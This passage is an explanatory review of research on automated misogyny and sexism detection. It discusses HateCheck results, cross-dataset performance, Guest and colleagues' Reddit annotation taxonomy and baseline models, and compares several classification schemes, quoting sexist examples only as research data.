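The first detector made about twice as many errors on sentences about women as on those about any other group. The second did badly on women and worse on disabled people. Perspective performed similarly on all seven groups, so not every detector had this weakness, even at the time. SiftNinja also performed similarly across groups, but only because it missed most hate of every kind. The percentages include errors on harmless sentences such as "I love women", so they don't measure only missed hate.

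The training labels probably explain the first detector's result. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to sort tweets into hateful, offensive or neither. The workers tended to rate racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist language as only offensive. Röttger and colleagues needed a binary label, so they counted "offensive" as not hateful, following Davidson and colleagues' definition. The detector would then have learned from thousands of tweets to classify insults to women as not hateful.

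Another HateCheck result fits this explanation. The same detector flagged none of the 15 sentences that use "bitch" in a friendly or reclaimed way, but it flagged all 32 reclaimed uses of two homophobic slurs. It had probably not learned to treat "bitch" as hateful. The crowdworkers weren't necessarily wrong, since people often use the word casually and Davidson and colleagues' search for listed terms probably picked up such uses. Their labels also can't fully explain the poor results on women, because the detector trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets did poorly there too.

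HateCheck doesn't test the subtler forms of misogyny. It uses the same sentences for every group, so it measures whether a detector recognises plain hatred when it targets women. Röttger and colleagues suggest that later tests cover misogynistic tropes.

The researchers tested the commercial products in December 2020 and January 2021, and developers have since moved to much more capable language models. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a 2026 system treats women differently from other groups. An extended version of the test covers ten languages with 36,582 sentences, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses it to test an early large language model. The original sentences are public, so a developer can run the same comparison on a current model.

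### Detectors tested on other people's data

Researchers usually test a detector on posts collected in the same way as its training posts. Yin and Zubiaga reviewed studies that trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, and performance fell in every study. F1 fell by about 30 points out of 100 for some of the best detectors from before 2019, and macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points for detectors based on BERT, depending on the pair of datasets.

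One of the older detectors scored high on Talat and Hovy's tweets partly because its creators had mistakenly used the test posts when preparing the training data. Its score fell by about 30 points on a dataset about hatred of women and immigrants. Some of the drop that this mistake doesn't explain is probably due to the narrow range of the training posts, since so many of them came from a few users.

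These experiments are weaker evidence about sexism than about hate speech in general. Only three of the twelve groups of studies that Yin and Zubiaga compared used the one collection devoted to misogyny. Several others used Talat and Hovy's tweets, which are only partly about sexism. Yin and Zubiaga cite an analysis in which Davidson and colleagues' "hate speech" category differed strongly from Talat and Hovy's "sexism" category, as would be expected if crowdworkers had labelled sexist tweets "offensive" instead. They also report that detectors transfer better between datasets with broad labels such as "toxic" than between those with narrower ones.

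Detectors trained on broader data may work better on new data. According to Dutta and colleagues, a detector did well on Italian data after training on a Spanish dataset intended to cover many kinds of sexist expressions, both open and subtle.

Kirk and colleagues read 100 test posts that all ten leading teams in their competition had got wrong. The annotators had mislabelled 24 of them. Of the 76 real errors, 52 were sexist posts that the detectors had missed, often because the posts used slang, irony or less common insults such as "hag". The other 24 errors were false alarms, including posts that condemned the mistreatment of women. These errors remained even though Kirk and colleagues had gathered their data by six methods instead of by keywords alone.

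### Which failures come from missing data?

The clearest evidence that training data can cause false alarms comes from experiments that change the data and keep the model the same. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, showed that an imbalance in training comments can create bias against words that name a group. If a word appears mainly in toxic comments, the model learns to treat the word itself as toxic. The experiments with edited posts support the same conclusion for gendered words, so there is good evidence that the make-up of the training data can cause false alarms about women.

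HateCheck provides weaker evidence about why detectors miss hate. The two versions of BERT, which had the same design but different training data, differed by 17 points in their scores on women, so the data clearly mattered. But the two datasets differ in size, topics, search terms and labels, and Röttger and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. They say their test gives only indirect insight into causes. The explanation based on the crowdworkers' labels is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it.

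There is some direct evidence that detectors perform worse on languages missing from their training data, though it concerns abuse in general. Yin and Zubiaga describe an experiment in which researchers trained a detector on English posts and tested it on careful human translations of the English test posts. Performance dropped more than three times as much for Turkish as for German, which is much closer to English. A misogyny detector would probably have the same problem, and it also would not have learned the insults and stereotypes specific to a culture, which translated posts don't contain.

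A shortage of examples is only one possible reason detectors miss subtle and benevolent sexism. *Automated Identification of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Discriminatory Texts* (2023) reports that a detector for discriminatory comments in software projects missed 56% of the comments that discredited people because of their gender or sexuality, although the dataset had 130 of them. It missed only 3% of insults about people's mothers, another category with more than 100 examples. The number of examples can't explain that difference. The insults contain obvious keywords and the discrediting comments often don't, so some misogyny is probably harder to detect even with a fair amount of data.

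If a detector misses a form of misogyny because the dataset has few examples of it, collecting more should help. If annotators have labelled that form harmless, adding more posts with the same labels will make the detector worse, and the dataset needs new labels instead. A binary label makes these two problems hard to tell apart, because a low score on "misogynistic" doesn't show which kinds of post the detector missed or how many of each it was trained on.

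## How does the division into pejoratives, treatment, derogation and personal attacks work?

A detector's mistakes are easier to understand if the test posts are labelled by the kind of misogyny they contain. *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) provides such labels for 6,383 posts and comments from Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. It was the first misogyny dataset built from Reddit, although social scientists had already described many misogynistic communities there.

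The team started with existing typologies of abuse and research on online misogyny, then revised their categories while testing them on small samples of the data. The resulting taxonomy has three levels.

### The three levels

The first level is a binary label that marks each entry (a post or comment) as misogynistic or not. Abuse of feminists counts as misogynistic.

The second level has four categories for misogynistic entries and three for the rest. An entry can have several second-level labels, but they must all come from the same group. The third level adds detail to some of these categories.

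| Second-level category | What it covers | Third level |
|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic pejorative | A word used to disparage women | None |
| Misogynistic treatment | Content that discusses, advocates or plans harmful or disrespectful treatment of women | Threatening language or disrespectful actions, each with its own themes |
| Misogynistic derogation | Content that demeans or belittles women | Intellectual inferiority, moral inferiority, sexual or physical limitations, or other; each implicit or explicit |
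| Gendered personal attack | An insult to a particular person whose abuse is misogynistic in nature | Gender of the target |
| Non-misogynistic personal attack | Any other insult to a particular person | Gender of the target |
| Counter speech | A challenge to earlier misogyny in the same thread | None |
| None of the categories | Everything else | None |

A pejorative can be an open slur, such as "slut", or coded slang. Incels, people who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, use "Stacy" for an attractive woman they consider out of reach and "Becky" for a more average one. An outsider could mistake both words for ordinary names.

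Treatment concerns what people do to women or would like to do. Threatening language expresses a wish or intention to harm women, or encourages others to harm them, through physical or sexual violence or an invasion of privacy such as publishing a home address. Disrespectful actions are subtler, with the writer treating women as lacking independence or not deserving it, for instance by controlling them, manipulating them or describing them only as sexual conquests. Guest and colleagues class all threatening language as explicit abuse and disrespectful actions as implicit abuse.

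Derogation covers demeaning judgements of women, whether explicit or implicit. Claims of moral inferiority include that women are shallow, promiscuous or untrustworthy. Claims about sexual and physical limitations include that women are ugly, unwilling to have sex or physically weak.

For personal attacks, annotators record whether the target is a woman, a man or someone whose gender is unclear. Men can receive misogynistic attacks too, often through insults to their mothers or wives. The category for non-misogynistic attacks lets researchers compare the abuse that women and men receive. It also partly addresses the problem Vidgen and Derczynski raised, that female politicians may receive extra abuse that never mentions their gender. Annotators can record that the target of such abuse was a woman, though the label doesn't show why she was insulted.

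### Sorting some comments

One of the milder examples in the paper is "Girls love your money more than you". Under the codebook, the written guide for annotators, this is misogynistic because it makes a hostile claim about women in general, and it is derogation because it belittles them. It implies that women are shallow, which comes under moral inferiority, and the abuse is implicit because there is no open insult.

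"I would never let my girlfriend do that" contains no insult. Guest and colleagues classify it as controlling, a kind of disrespectful action within the treatment category, because the speaker assumes the right to decide what a woman may do. The label depends on context, though. If "that" meant driving home drunk, many readers would see concern, and an annotator who had read the thread might not call it misogynistic.

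The paper's example of a non-misogynistic attack is "Hilary Clinton has no clue what she's talking about, idiot!" Annotators record that the target is a woman, but nothing in the sentence connects the insult to her gender. If the writer had added "typical woman", the comment would become a gendered personal attack, and probably also derogation for intellectual inferiority.

An invented comment shows how labels can combine: "The Stacies at my gym only talk to rich guys." "Stacies" is a pejorative, and the whole sentence is implicit derogation because it suggests that women are morally inferior. Annotators would give the comment both labels and highlight the relevant words for each, which Guest and colleagues call a span. Spans are most useful in long posts, where it might otherwise be hard to tell which sentence a label refers to.

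### Where the categories overlap

Derogation and personal attacks are hard to separate. The paper's explicit example of intellectual inferiority is a remark about a particular woman that also contains a slur, so it could plausibly be labelled as derogation, a pejorative and a personal attack. The example of explicit physical derogation compares Diane Abbott, a Black British politician, to a monkey, so it also attacks a named person. The comparison is racist too, but the released data have no field for race.

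When annotators can apply several labels, they don't have to choose between categories that both fit, but they still have to notice every category that applies. Two annotators could agree that a comment insults a woman's intelligence and still label it differently because only one of them also ticked "personal attack".

If an entry contained both misogyny and a non-misogynistic personal attack, annotators labelled only the misogyny, so that no entry fell on both sides of the binary label. Guest and colleagues say such entries were very rare.

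Some kinds of sexism have no obvious place in the scheme. Benevolent statements, such as the one about men cherishing and protecting women, threaten nobody and sound like praise. An annotator could stretch "disrespectful actions" to include them, since they treat women as not fully independent, or decide that they aren't abuse. Deligianni, Horne and Doumas (2026) object in *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* that the categories cover mainly hostile sexism.

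### Choosing the Reddit threads

Keyword sampling biases a dataset towards explicit abuse, so Guest and colleagues sampled by community instead. They started with 12 subreddits that earlier research had identified as misogynistic, such as r/TheRedPill and r/MensRights, and added 22 that the moderators of those subreddits recommended in their sidebars. Some of the additions discuss women without being misogynistic, such as r/exredpill, a support group for people who have left r/TheRedPill.

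A detector trained only on these 34 communities might learn little beyond their particular style of misogyny. The team therefore also took popular threads from 71 randomly chosen subreddits, which supplied 16% of the entries. In total, they collected 672 threads between February and May 2020, all but one in English.

Of the 34 chosen communities, r/MGTOW (short for "Men Going Their Own Way") supplied the most entries, at 601, while 13 supplied a dozen or fewer. The dataset is therefore narrower than the number of communities suggests.

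Some of the most extreme communities are also missing. *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (Yoder, Perry and colleagues, 2023) points out that the dataset contains nothing from banned incel subreddits such as r/braincels. The paper studied over six million comments from incels.is, a forum that opened after Reddit banned r/incels, and found that almost a quarter of the forum's mentions of women were derogatory words coined in the community, such as "femoids". The Reddit data probably contains few of these words for a detector to learn from.

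The team collected whole threads instead of separate posts, and annotators read the entries in order. Because the dataset keeps whole threads, most of its text is harmless. Only 8.1% of the entries were misogynistic, even though most came from communities chosen for the subject. The share was 24% in Kirk and colleagues' dataset of individually selected comments.

### Six annotators and a weekly meeting

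Earlier researchers had found that untrained crowdworkers struggle to identify misogyny, so Guest and colleagues hired six annotators and trained them with the codebook, which they updated as the annotators gave feedback. The five who shared basic information about themselves were four women and one man, all white British and aged 18 to 29. They knew social media well, and three had experienced online abuse. But this is a small and similar group to decide what counts as misogyny.

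Two annotators labelled 43% of the entries independently, and three labelled the other 57%. The team accepted an entry's labels without discussion only if all its annotators had made the same choices at all three levels and highlighted the same words. The annotators discussed the remaining entries at weekly meetings until they agreed on a label or labels. A doctoral researcher who had developed the taxonomy led these meetings and made sure the final labels followed it.

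Unlike a majority vote, a meeting lets someone who has spotted a coded insult explain it to the others. Meetings also give the facilitator a lot of influence, especially if the facilitator wrote the categories. The final labels are best understood as a careful application of the codebook, and other readers might judge the same entries differently. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers relabel 400 of the entries for *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. By majority vote, the crowdworkers labelled 97 entries misogynistic, compared with 47 in the original labels.

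Annotators originally labelled 149 entries as counter speech, but only 10 kept the label after the meetings. One annotator had made 39% of the original counter-speech labels. According to Guest and colleagues, the annotators needed time to distinguish comments that merely supported women from comments that answered earlier misogyny. Guest and colleagues released the 15,816 original labels alongside the final ones, so other researchers can check what the meetings changed.

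### How common each kind was

The final dataset has 6,567 labels, slightly more than the number of entries because some entries have several. The table gives the count for each category and the annotators' kappa before the meetings.

| Category | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic pejorative | 276 | 0.559 |
| Misogynistic treatment | 103 | 0.210 |
| Misogynistic derogation | 285 | 0.364 |
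| Gendered personal attack | 35 | 0.145 |
| Non-misogynistic personal attack | 43 | 0.239 |
| Counter speech | 10 | 0.179 |
| None of the categories | 5,815 | 0.485 |

About 517 entries (8.1%) are misogynistic, and they have 699 labels across the four categories, an average of about 1.35 per entry. Pejoratives and derogation make up four-fifths of these labels.

"Bitch", the most frequent slur, accounts for 43 of the pejoratives. The coded slang term "Stacy" and its plural, which a keyword list could easily omit, account for 45.

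Within the treatment category, annotators gave 85 labels for disrespectful actions, half of them for seduction and conquest, and 18 for threatening language. Thirteen of the 18 concerned physical violence, three sexual violence and two privacy. Threats may be more common online than these counts indicate, since public threads contain no private messages and moderators may already have removed some.

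Of the derogation labels, 182 were implicit and 103 explicit. Slightly more than half were for moral inferiority, 32 for intellectual inferiority, and 26 for sexual or physical limitations. The remaining 79, more than a quarter, were labelled "other", and 60 of those were implicit. This suggests that the three named kinds leave out a good deal of what people in these forums say about women, especially when they say it indirectly.

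Of the 78 personal attacks, misogynistic and non-misogynistic combined, 64 targeted women, 10 targeted men, and four targeted someone whose gender was unclear. Half of the 64 attacks on women were misogynistic. A dataset with only a binary misogyny label would have put the other 32 in the same class as comments containing no abuse. These communities talk about women constantly, so the ratio of women to men among the targets is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole.

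### Agreement on the binary label and on the categories

For the binary label, the annotators' kappa was 0.484, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Guest and colleagues accept that this looks low by the usual standards of language research, but they cite other abuse datasets with similar or lower scores, including a corpus of Italian tweets with kappas from 0.37 for offensive content to 0.54 for hate speech.

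Annotator agreement varies widely across the sub-categories. It is highest for pejoratives, which mainly require recognising a word, and lowest for gendered personal attacks, which require deciding whether an insult to one woman is about her being a woman.

Rarity explains some of the variation in kappa. With 35 gendered personal attacks among more than 6,000 entries, a few disagreements would lower that category's kappa considerably. But rarity can't explain the gap between pejoratives and derogation, which have almost the same number of final labels (276 and 285) but kappas of 0.559 and 0.364. Judging whether a sentence belittles women seems to be harder than recognising a slur.

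### What the baseline models achieved

Guest and colleagues trained three models to classify entries as misogynistic or not. They used 80% of the entries for training and kept 1,277 for testing, of which 103 were misogynistic.

The simplest model was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an entry. The other two were a standard BERT and a version the table calls weighted BERT. The data contain about eleven harmless entries for every misogynistic one, so a model can do well in training by rarely flagging anything. To counter this, the team multiplied weighted BERT's training penalty for errors on misogynistic entries by the ratio between the two classes.

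The table also includes a program that never flags anything. The counts for the logistic regression and the standard BERT follow from their precision and recall.

| Model | Misogynistic entries found (of 103) | False alarms (of 1,174) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
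| BERT | 31 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Weighted BERT | 52 | 86 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

The abstract reports an accuracy of 0.93 from the standard BERT and an F1 of 0.43 from the weighted BERT, without making clear that these are different models. The accuracy is only slightly higher than the 0.92 reached by a program that never flags anything. The weighted BERT has the highest F1 of the models, but it is less accurate than that program.

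The results for weighted BERT are worth working through, because the team's error analysis uses this model:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic | 52 | 51 | 103 |
| Not misogynistic | 86 | 1,088 | 1,174 |
| Total | 138 | 1,139 | 1,277 |

The classifier flagged 138 entries and was right about 52, so its precision is 52 / 138 = 0.38. It found 52 of the 103 misogynistic entries, a recall of 0.50. Its F1 is 0.43, and its accuracy is (52 + 1,088) / 1,277 = 0.89. A moderator who relied on it would see about half the misogynistic entries and would read more than two and a half flagged entries for each misogynistic one.

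Weighting mostly exchanged missed entries for false alarms. The weighted BERT found 21 more misogynistic entries than the standard version but raised 71 more false alarms, and F1 rose by only 0.01. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 103 misogynistic entries in the test set. Even the recall of 0.50 is uncertain by about ±0.10.

The weighted model's macro F1 is 0.69, lower than the 0.82 of the best baseline in the competition by Kirk and colleagues. The two scores come from different test sets, so they don't show which model is better. Kirk and colleagues also had a larger dataset, which would have made the task easier to learn.

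### What the sub-categories showed about the errors

Guest and colleagues used their finer labels to sort weighted BERT's 51 misses and 86 false alarms by kind.

Of the 51 missed entries, 24 were labelled as derogation, 19 as pejoratives, 7 as treatment and 2 as personal attacks. Guest and colleagues conclude that the model missed implicit and explicit derogation at roughly similar rates, and that no kind of derogation was more likely to be missed than another. But 24 entries spread over four subcategories and two strengths are too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

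The paper does not give the number of test entries in each category, so the miss rates are estimates. If the test set held a fifth of the labels in each category, the model missed about 42% of the derogation labels and about 34% each of the pejorative and treatment labels. Derogation may have been slightly harder for the model, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

It's more surprising that the model missed so many pejoratives. Six of the 19 misses involved "Stacy" and another 11 involved one of two very common slurs, all of which a word search would have found. "Stacy" and "Stacies" have 45 labels in the whole dataset, so the test set should contain about nine, and the model missed six or more. BERT may have learned from ordinary text that Stacy is a name and seen too few examples to learn the slang meaning. That doesn't explain why the model missed open slurs, and Guest and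 colleagues don't offer a reason.

The models often got derogation wrong because they saw one entry at a time, while the annotators had read the conversation. In one missed comment, the writer mocks "their" tiny brains, and only the earlier comments show that "their" refers to women. No model could reliably label that comment from its text alone. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't help much, but giving the model the earlier comments might. The released data record which entry each comment replies to, so other researchers can try this.

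The model missed a threat in which the writer looked forward to a chance to beat a woman in revenge. Guest and colleagues say that the model couldn't recognise this form of violence without seeing other uses of the writer's phrase in training. The whole dataset has only 18 labels for threatening language, so the training set would have had about 14.

Of the 86 false alarms, three were non-misogynistic personal attacks. The other 83 had the label "none of the categories", and all of them mentioned women in some way. One was a comment in r/seduction that recommended marrying your dream woman over having constant sex. Another criticised a man for calling a woman ugly. Nozza and colleagues measured the same tendency to wrongly flag text about women, but in artificial sentences rather than real comments.

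Some false alarms depend on how the codebook defines its categories. The model flagged a comment that called some men "simps", an insult used in the manosphere (a loose network of anti-feminist communities) for a man who cares too much about a woman. The codebook doesn't count "simp" as a misogynistic pejorative, although the word probably appears in many misogynistic entries. Someone who sees the insult as a way of punishing men for respecting women would consider the flag correct. The sub-categories help because they narrow the dispute to one word in one category.

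### Too few examples to train on

All three models learned only the binary label, not the sub-categories. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that these may be too small to classify separately.

An 80/20 split of the 35 gendered personal attacks would leave 28 for training and seven for testing, so each attack a classifier caught or missed would change recall by 0.14. There are only three labels for sexual violence, so the test set might not contain any. The team suggest that other researchers use the taxonomy and annotation process to collect more entries, particularly misogynistic ones.

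Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) adapted some of the categories for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a study of how crowdworkers label tweets. Kirk and colleagues combined the dataset with six others to train a classifier that helped them find sexist comments. They kept only the binary label from each dataset, without the sub-categories, because the seven datasets used inconsistent definitions and categories.

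## How do other classification schemes divide sexist speech?

Research teams divide sexist speech in different ways. Some sort posts by what the words do, such as threatening or belittling women. Others sort posts by the attitude behind the words or the experience the writer is reporting. The choice affects which posts count as sexist at all, and is partly why Kirk and colleagues could use only the yes-or-no labels from the datasets they pooled.

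### What the words do

*Automatic Identification and Classification of Misogynistic Language on Twitter* (Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso, 2018) presents a corpus of 4,454 tweets, about half of them misogynistic. The researchers sorted the misogynistic tweets into five categories taken from Bailey Poland's work on online harassment. Two competitions in 2018 reused the scheme. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2018) describes the data for one of them, 5,000 tweets in English and 5,000 in Italian. The table combines that competition's training and test sets.

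| Category | What it covers | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discredit | Slurs against women with no larger intention | 1,155 | 738 |
| Sexual harassment and threats of violence | Sexual advances, requests for sexual favours, threats | 396 | 601 |
| Stereotype and objectification | A fixed, oversimplified idea of women, or remarks on their physical appeal | 319 | 843 |
| Dominance | Claims that men are superior to women | 272 | 132 |
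| Derailing | Justifying the abuse of women, denying men's responsibility, or diverting the conversation | 103 | 26 |
| All misogynistic tweets | | 2,245 | 2,340 |

Each misogynistic tweet has exactly one category. Annotators can choose "discredit" only after deciding that the writer had no larger aim, so it works as a leftover class, and it contains just over half of the misogynistic English tweets. Annotators also recorded whether the abuse targeted a particular person, as it did in 65% of the misogynistic English tweets, or women in general.

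The proportions vary even within one language. Dominance makes up 8% of the misogynistic tweets in the English training set and 27% in the test set, while discredit falls from 57% to 31%. The two sets may contain different kinds of tweets, or the annotators may have applied the categories differently. Either way, the counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of misogyny is on Twitter.

### The attitude behind the words

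Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, base their scheme on Glick and Fiske's distinction between hostile and benevolent sexism. They thought earlier work had missed the benevolent kind, so they searched Twitter for phrases such as "smart for a girl" and hashtags such as #adaywithoutwomen. They picked out the benevolent tweets by hand, and three other people checked them.

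They labelled a tweet benevolent if it fell on the friendly side of any of three themes from Glick and Fiske's theory, each of which also has a hostile side. In paternalism, the hostile side is "Women should stay at home", and the friendly side is the belief that women need protection. In the theme of differences between the sexes, the hostile side can be a claim that women are incompetent at work, and the friendly side can be praise such as "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!" In heterosexuality, the hostile side is sexual contempt, and the friendly side is a romantic idea of women.

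The resulting corpus has 712 benevolent tweets, 2,254 hostile ones and 7,129 others, not counting retweets. Jha and Mamidi classed as hostile all the tweets that Talat and Hovy had labelled sexist, without sorting them by attitude. Since the two classes come from different searches, the ratio of three to one is weak evidence of which attitude is more common. The collection had about ten copies of each benevolent tweet, compared with one and a half of each hostile one. Jha and Mamidi suggest that people share benevolent sexism more because it seems harmless or even romantic. That may be right, but a search for popular hashtags would also find widely shared tweets.

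Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, took a broader view of attitudes. They collected statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, and one of the team grouped 91 sexist statements into four categories:

- Behavioural expectations prescribe how women, or men, should act. An example is the view that a woman shouldn't appear smarter than the man she is dating.
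- Stereotypes and comparisons describe supposed differences, as in "Men are better leaders than women."
- Endorsements of inequality accept that men and women are treated unequally and defend it.
- The last category covers denying that inequality exists and rejecting feminism.

Questionnaires measure opinions, but much abuse doesn't express one. For example, "Who asked you? Stupid bitch" makes no claim about women in general. Samory and colleagues therefore added a second label for phrasing, which can be civil, uncivil but not sexist, or uncivil and sexist. They count a message as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is. "A slut's place is in the kitchen" is sexist in both.

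They then paid crowdworkers to apply this codebook to samples from older datasets and to tweets they had collected by searching for "call me sexist, but". They removed that phrase before labelling, because a pilot had shown that it primed people to see sexism. Five people judged each tweet, and it counted as sexist if at least three said it was.

| Source of tweets | Original label | Relabelled | Sexist under the new codebook |
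|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and Mamidi | Benevolent | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Talat and Hovy | Sexist | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Talat and Hovy | Neither sexist nor racist | 678 | 8 (1%) |
| Samory and colleagues' own search | None | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |

Only 34% of the 1,356 tweets that earlier teams had labeled sexist kept the label. Dutta and colleagues' review reports about 60%, which matches the "call me sexist, but" tweets instead.

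Many of the "hostile" tweets were rude without being sexist. One wished that a contestant on a cookery programme would be hit by a bus. Samory and colleagues conclude that the earlier teams had mislabelled most of these tweets. Their conclusion is convincing for the hostile tweets but less so for the benevolent ones. When the crowdworkers judged the questionnaire statements, whose correct answers were known, they got only 21 of 764 wrong, but most of these expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men. Some of the 495 "benevolent" tweets that lost their label may therefore be sexist in ways the crowdworkers didn't recognise.

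### The experience someone reports

*Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework* (Parikh, Abburi and colleagues, 2019) labels 13,023 accounts of sexism using 23 categories. The accounts come from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people describe sexism they have suffered or witnessed. Some categories describe remarks, such as body shaming and mansplaining (a man condescendingly explaining something to a woman who knows it well). Others describe events or conditions, such as rape, unequal pay and a hostile workplace. A social scientist directed the choice of categories, partly with public policy in mind.

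An account of sexism can have several labels because one incident often involves several kinds. In one account, a woman overhears a co-worker saying she should be in more team photos because she is pleasing to the eye. Annotators labelled it as hyper-sexualisation, sexual harassment and a hostile work environment.

Parikh and colleagues point out that the labels "hostile" and "benevolent" describe how someone expressed sexism, which a victim's account may not include. For example, a woman who writes "My manager pays the men in my team more than me" is reporting sexism, but her account contains no sexist remark to classify as hostile or benevolent.

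Twenty-three categories were too many for training a classifier, so the team merged those with fewer than 400 accounts into others, leaving 14. The released data keep all 23. The team combined rape with other sexual assault, and unequal pay with hostile workplace. It put mansplaining, gaslighting (manipulating a woman into doubting her own sanity), sexism based on religion, and non-sexual physical violence into "other", so a classifier trained on the 14 categories would give mansplaining and kidnapping the same label.

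### Categories within categories

Kirk and colleagues also sort posts by what the words do, but their annotators gave each sexist comment one of four categories and then one of eleven finer ones. They avoided categories based on the writer's motive or the effect on the reader, because motives are hard to judge without context and the same remark harms people differently. Of the 20,000 comments from Gab and Reddit, 4,854 are sexist.

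| Category | Finer category | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement (443) | Threats of harm | 80 |
| | Incitement and encouragement of harm | 363 |
| Derogation (2,271) | Descriptive attacks, such as negative claims about women's abilities or morals | 1,024 |
| | Aggressive and emotive attacks, including slurs | 961 |
| | Dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification | 286 |
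| Animosity (1,665) | Casual use of gendered slurs and insults | 910 |
| | Immutable gender differences and stereotypes | 596 |
| | Backhanded gendered compliments | 91 |
| | Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 68 |
| Prejudiced discussion (475) | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 |
| | Supporting systemic discrimination against women | 368 |

For slurs, the category again depends on the writer's motive. An annotator who finds the word "bitch" has to decide whether the writer meant to attack women. If so, the comment is an aggressive attack and belongs to derogation. If the writer used the word casually, for instance to tell a man to stop complaining, the comment belongs to animosity.

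Kirk and colleagues' scheme puts friendly-sounding sexism under backhanded compliments, but they found only 91 examples, and even fewer condescending explanations. They had chosen their six sampling methods partly to make sure that every finer category appeared, so a team that relied on slurs as keywords would probably have found fewer of both.

The Danish dataset that includes neosexism, described in *Annotating Online Misogyny* (Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski, 2021), has four levels of labels for posts from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Annotators first decided whether a post was abusive, and then whether its target was an individual, a group, something else or nobody. If the target was a group, they recorded whether the abuse was racist, misogynistic or of another kind. They then sorted the misogynistic posts into six types. They could choose only one label at each level, because the team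 thought overlapping labels like those of Parikh and colleagues would be hard to apply.

Zeinert and colleagues divide misogyny into six types. Four come from Anzovino and colleagues' scheme: discredit, dominance, harassment, and stereotypes and objectification. Zeinert and colleagues added benevolent sexism and neosexism, and dropped derailing because they found no examples. About 7% of their roughly 27,900 comments were misogynistic. Of these, about 1,300 were neosexism, about 300 were discredit, and about 200 were stereotypes and objectification. The other three types had between 45 and 70 comments each.

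The Danish codebook's definition of neosexism includes justifying the abuse of women, which is classed as derailing in the competition data. Another team might therefore have labelled some of the 1,300 posts as derailing.

The order of the levels also affects which posts are labelled as misogyny. The codebook's examples of attacks on individuals include a post that calls a woman a liar and uses a Danish insult close to "bitch". Because annotators file it under "individual", they never assign it a misogyny type. Guest and colleagues would probably label the same post as misogynistic, since their scheme counts "bitch" as a pejorative.

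| Scheme | Principle | Categories of sexism | Several labels? | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anzovino and colleagues | What the words do | 5 | No | Twitter | 4,454 tweets, about half misogynistic |
| Jha and Mamidi | Attitude | 2 | No | Twitter | 10,095 tweets, 2,966 sexist |
| Samory and colleagues | Attitude, with phrasing labelled separately | 4, plus sexist phrasing | One for content, one for phrasing | Twitter and questionnaires | 4,078 texts, 1,778 sexist |
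| Parikh and colleagues | Experience reported | 23 | Yes | Everyday Sexism Project | 13,023 accounts |
| Kirk and colleagues | What the words do, at two levels | 4, divided into 11 | No | Gab and Reddit | 20,000 comments, 4,854 sexist |
| Zeinert and colleagues | Target of the abuse, then its type | 6 | No | Danish Facebook, Twitter and Reddit | About 27,900 comments, 7% misogynistic |
| Guest and colleagues | What the words do, at up to three levels | 4, some divided further | Yes | Reddit | 6,383 entries, about 517 misogynistic |

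### Two sentences under four schemes

The Danish codebook uses "Women are less intelligent than men" as an example of dominance. Kirk and colleagues use "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as an example of a backhanded compliment. The table gives the most likely labels under four of the schemes. Where a paper has no matching example, the label is based on the paper's definitions.

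| Scheme | "Women are less intelligent than men" | "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" |
|---|---|---|
| Anzovino and colleagues | Dominance | Stereotype and objectification, or not misogynistic |
| Jha and Mamidi | Hostile | Benevolent |
| Kirk and colleagues | Derogation (descriptive attack), or animosity (gender differences) | Animosity (backhanded compliment) |
| Guest and colleagues | Derogation (intellectual inferiority) | Derogation (physical limitations), or not misogynistic |

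Annotators using any of the four schemes would count the claim about intelligence as sexist or misogynistic, but they would classify it by different features. Under Anzovino and colleagues' scheme, it is dominance because it ranks men above women. If the writer had said only "Women are stupid", that label would probably change to discredit, while Guest and colleagues' label would stay the same.

Kirk and colleagues' definitions allow two labels for the sentence. It is a negative generalisation about women's intellect, which makes it a descriptive attack, but it also asserts a difference between the sexes, which could make it animosity. Annotators have to choose one, and the choice affects the broad category as well as the finer one. "Descriptive attack" seems the better fit.

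The sentence about flowers is the first that some schemes might leave unlabelled. Jha and Mamidi would clearly call it benevolent, since their example of protective paternalism is nearly the same sentence. Under the Reddit scheme, an annotator could label it derogation because of the word "delicate", since that category includes belittling remarks about women's physical weakness. Jha and Mamidi's version says only that women are like flowers, so it might go unlabelled under the Reddit scheme. Anzovino and colleagues' definition of a stereotype fits the sentence well. But the organisers of the later Italian competition labelled "women should be protected" as not misogynistic, so annotators working in that tradition might also leave the sentence about flowers unlabelled.

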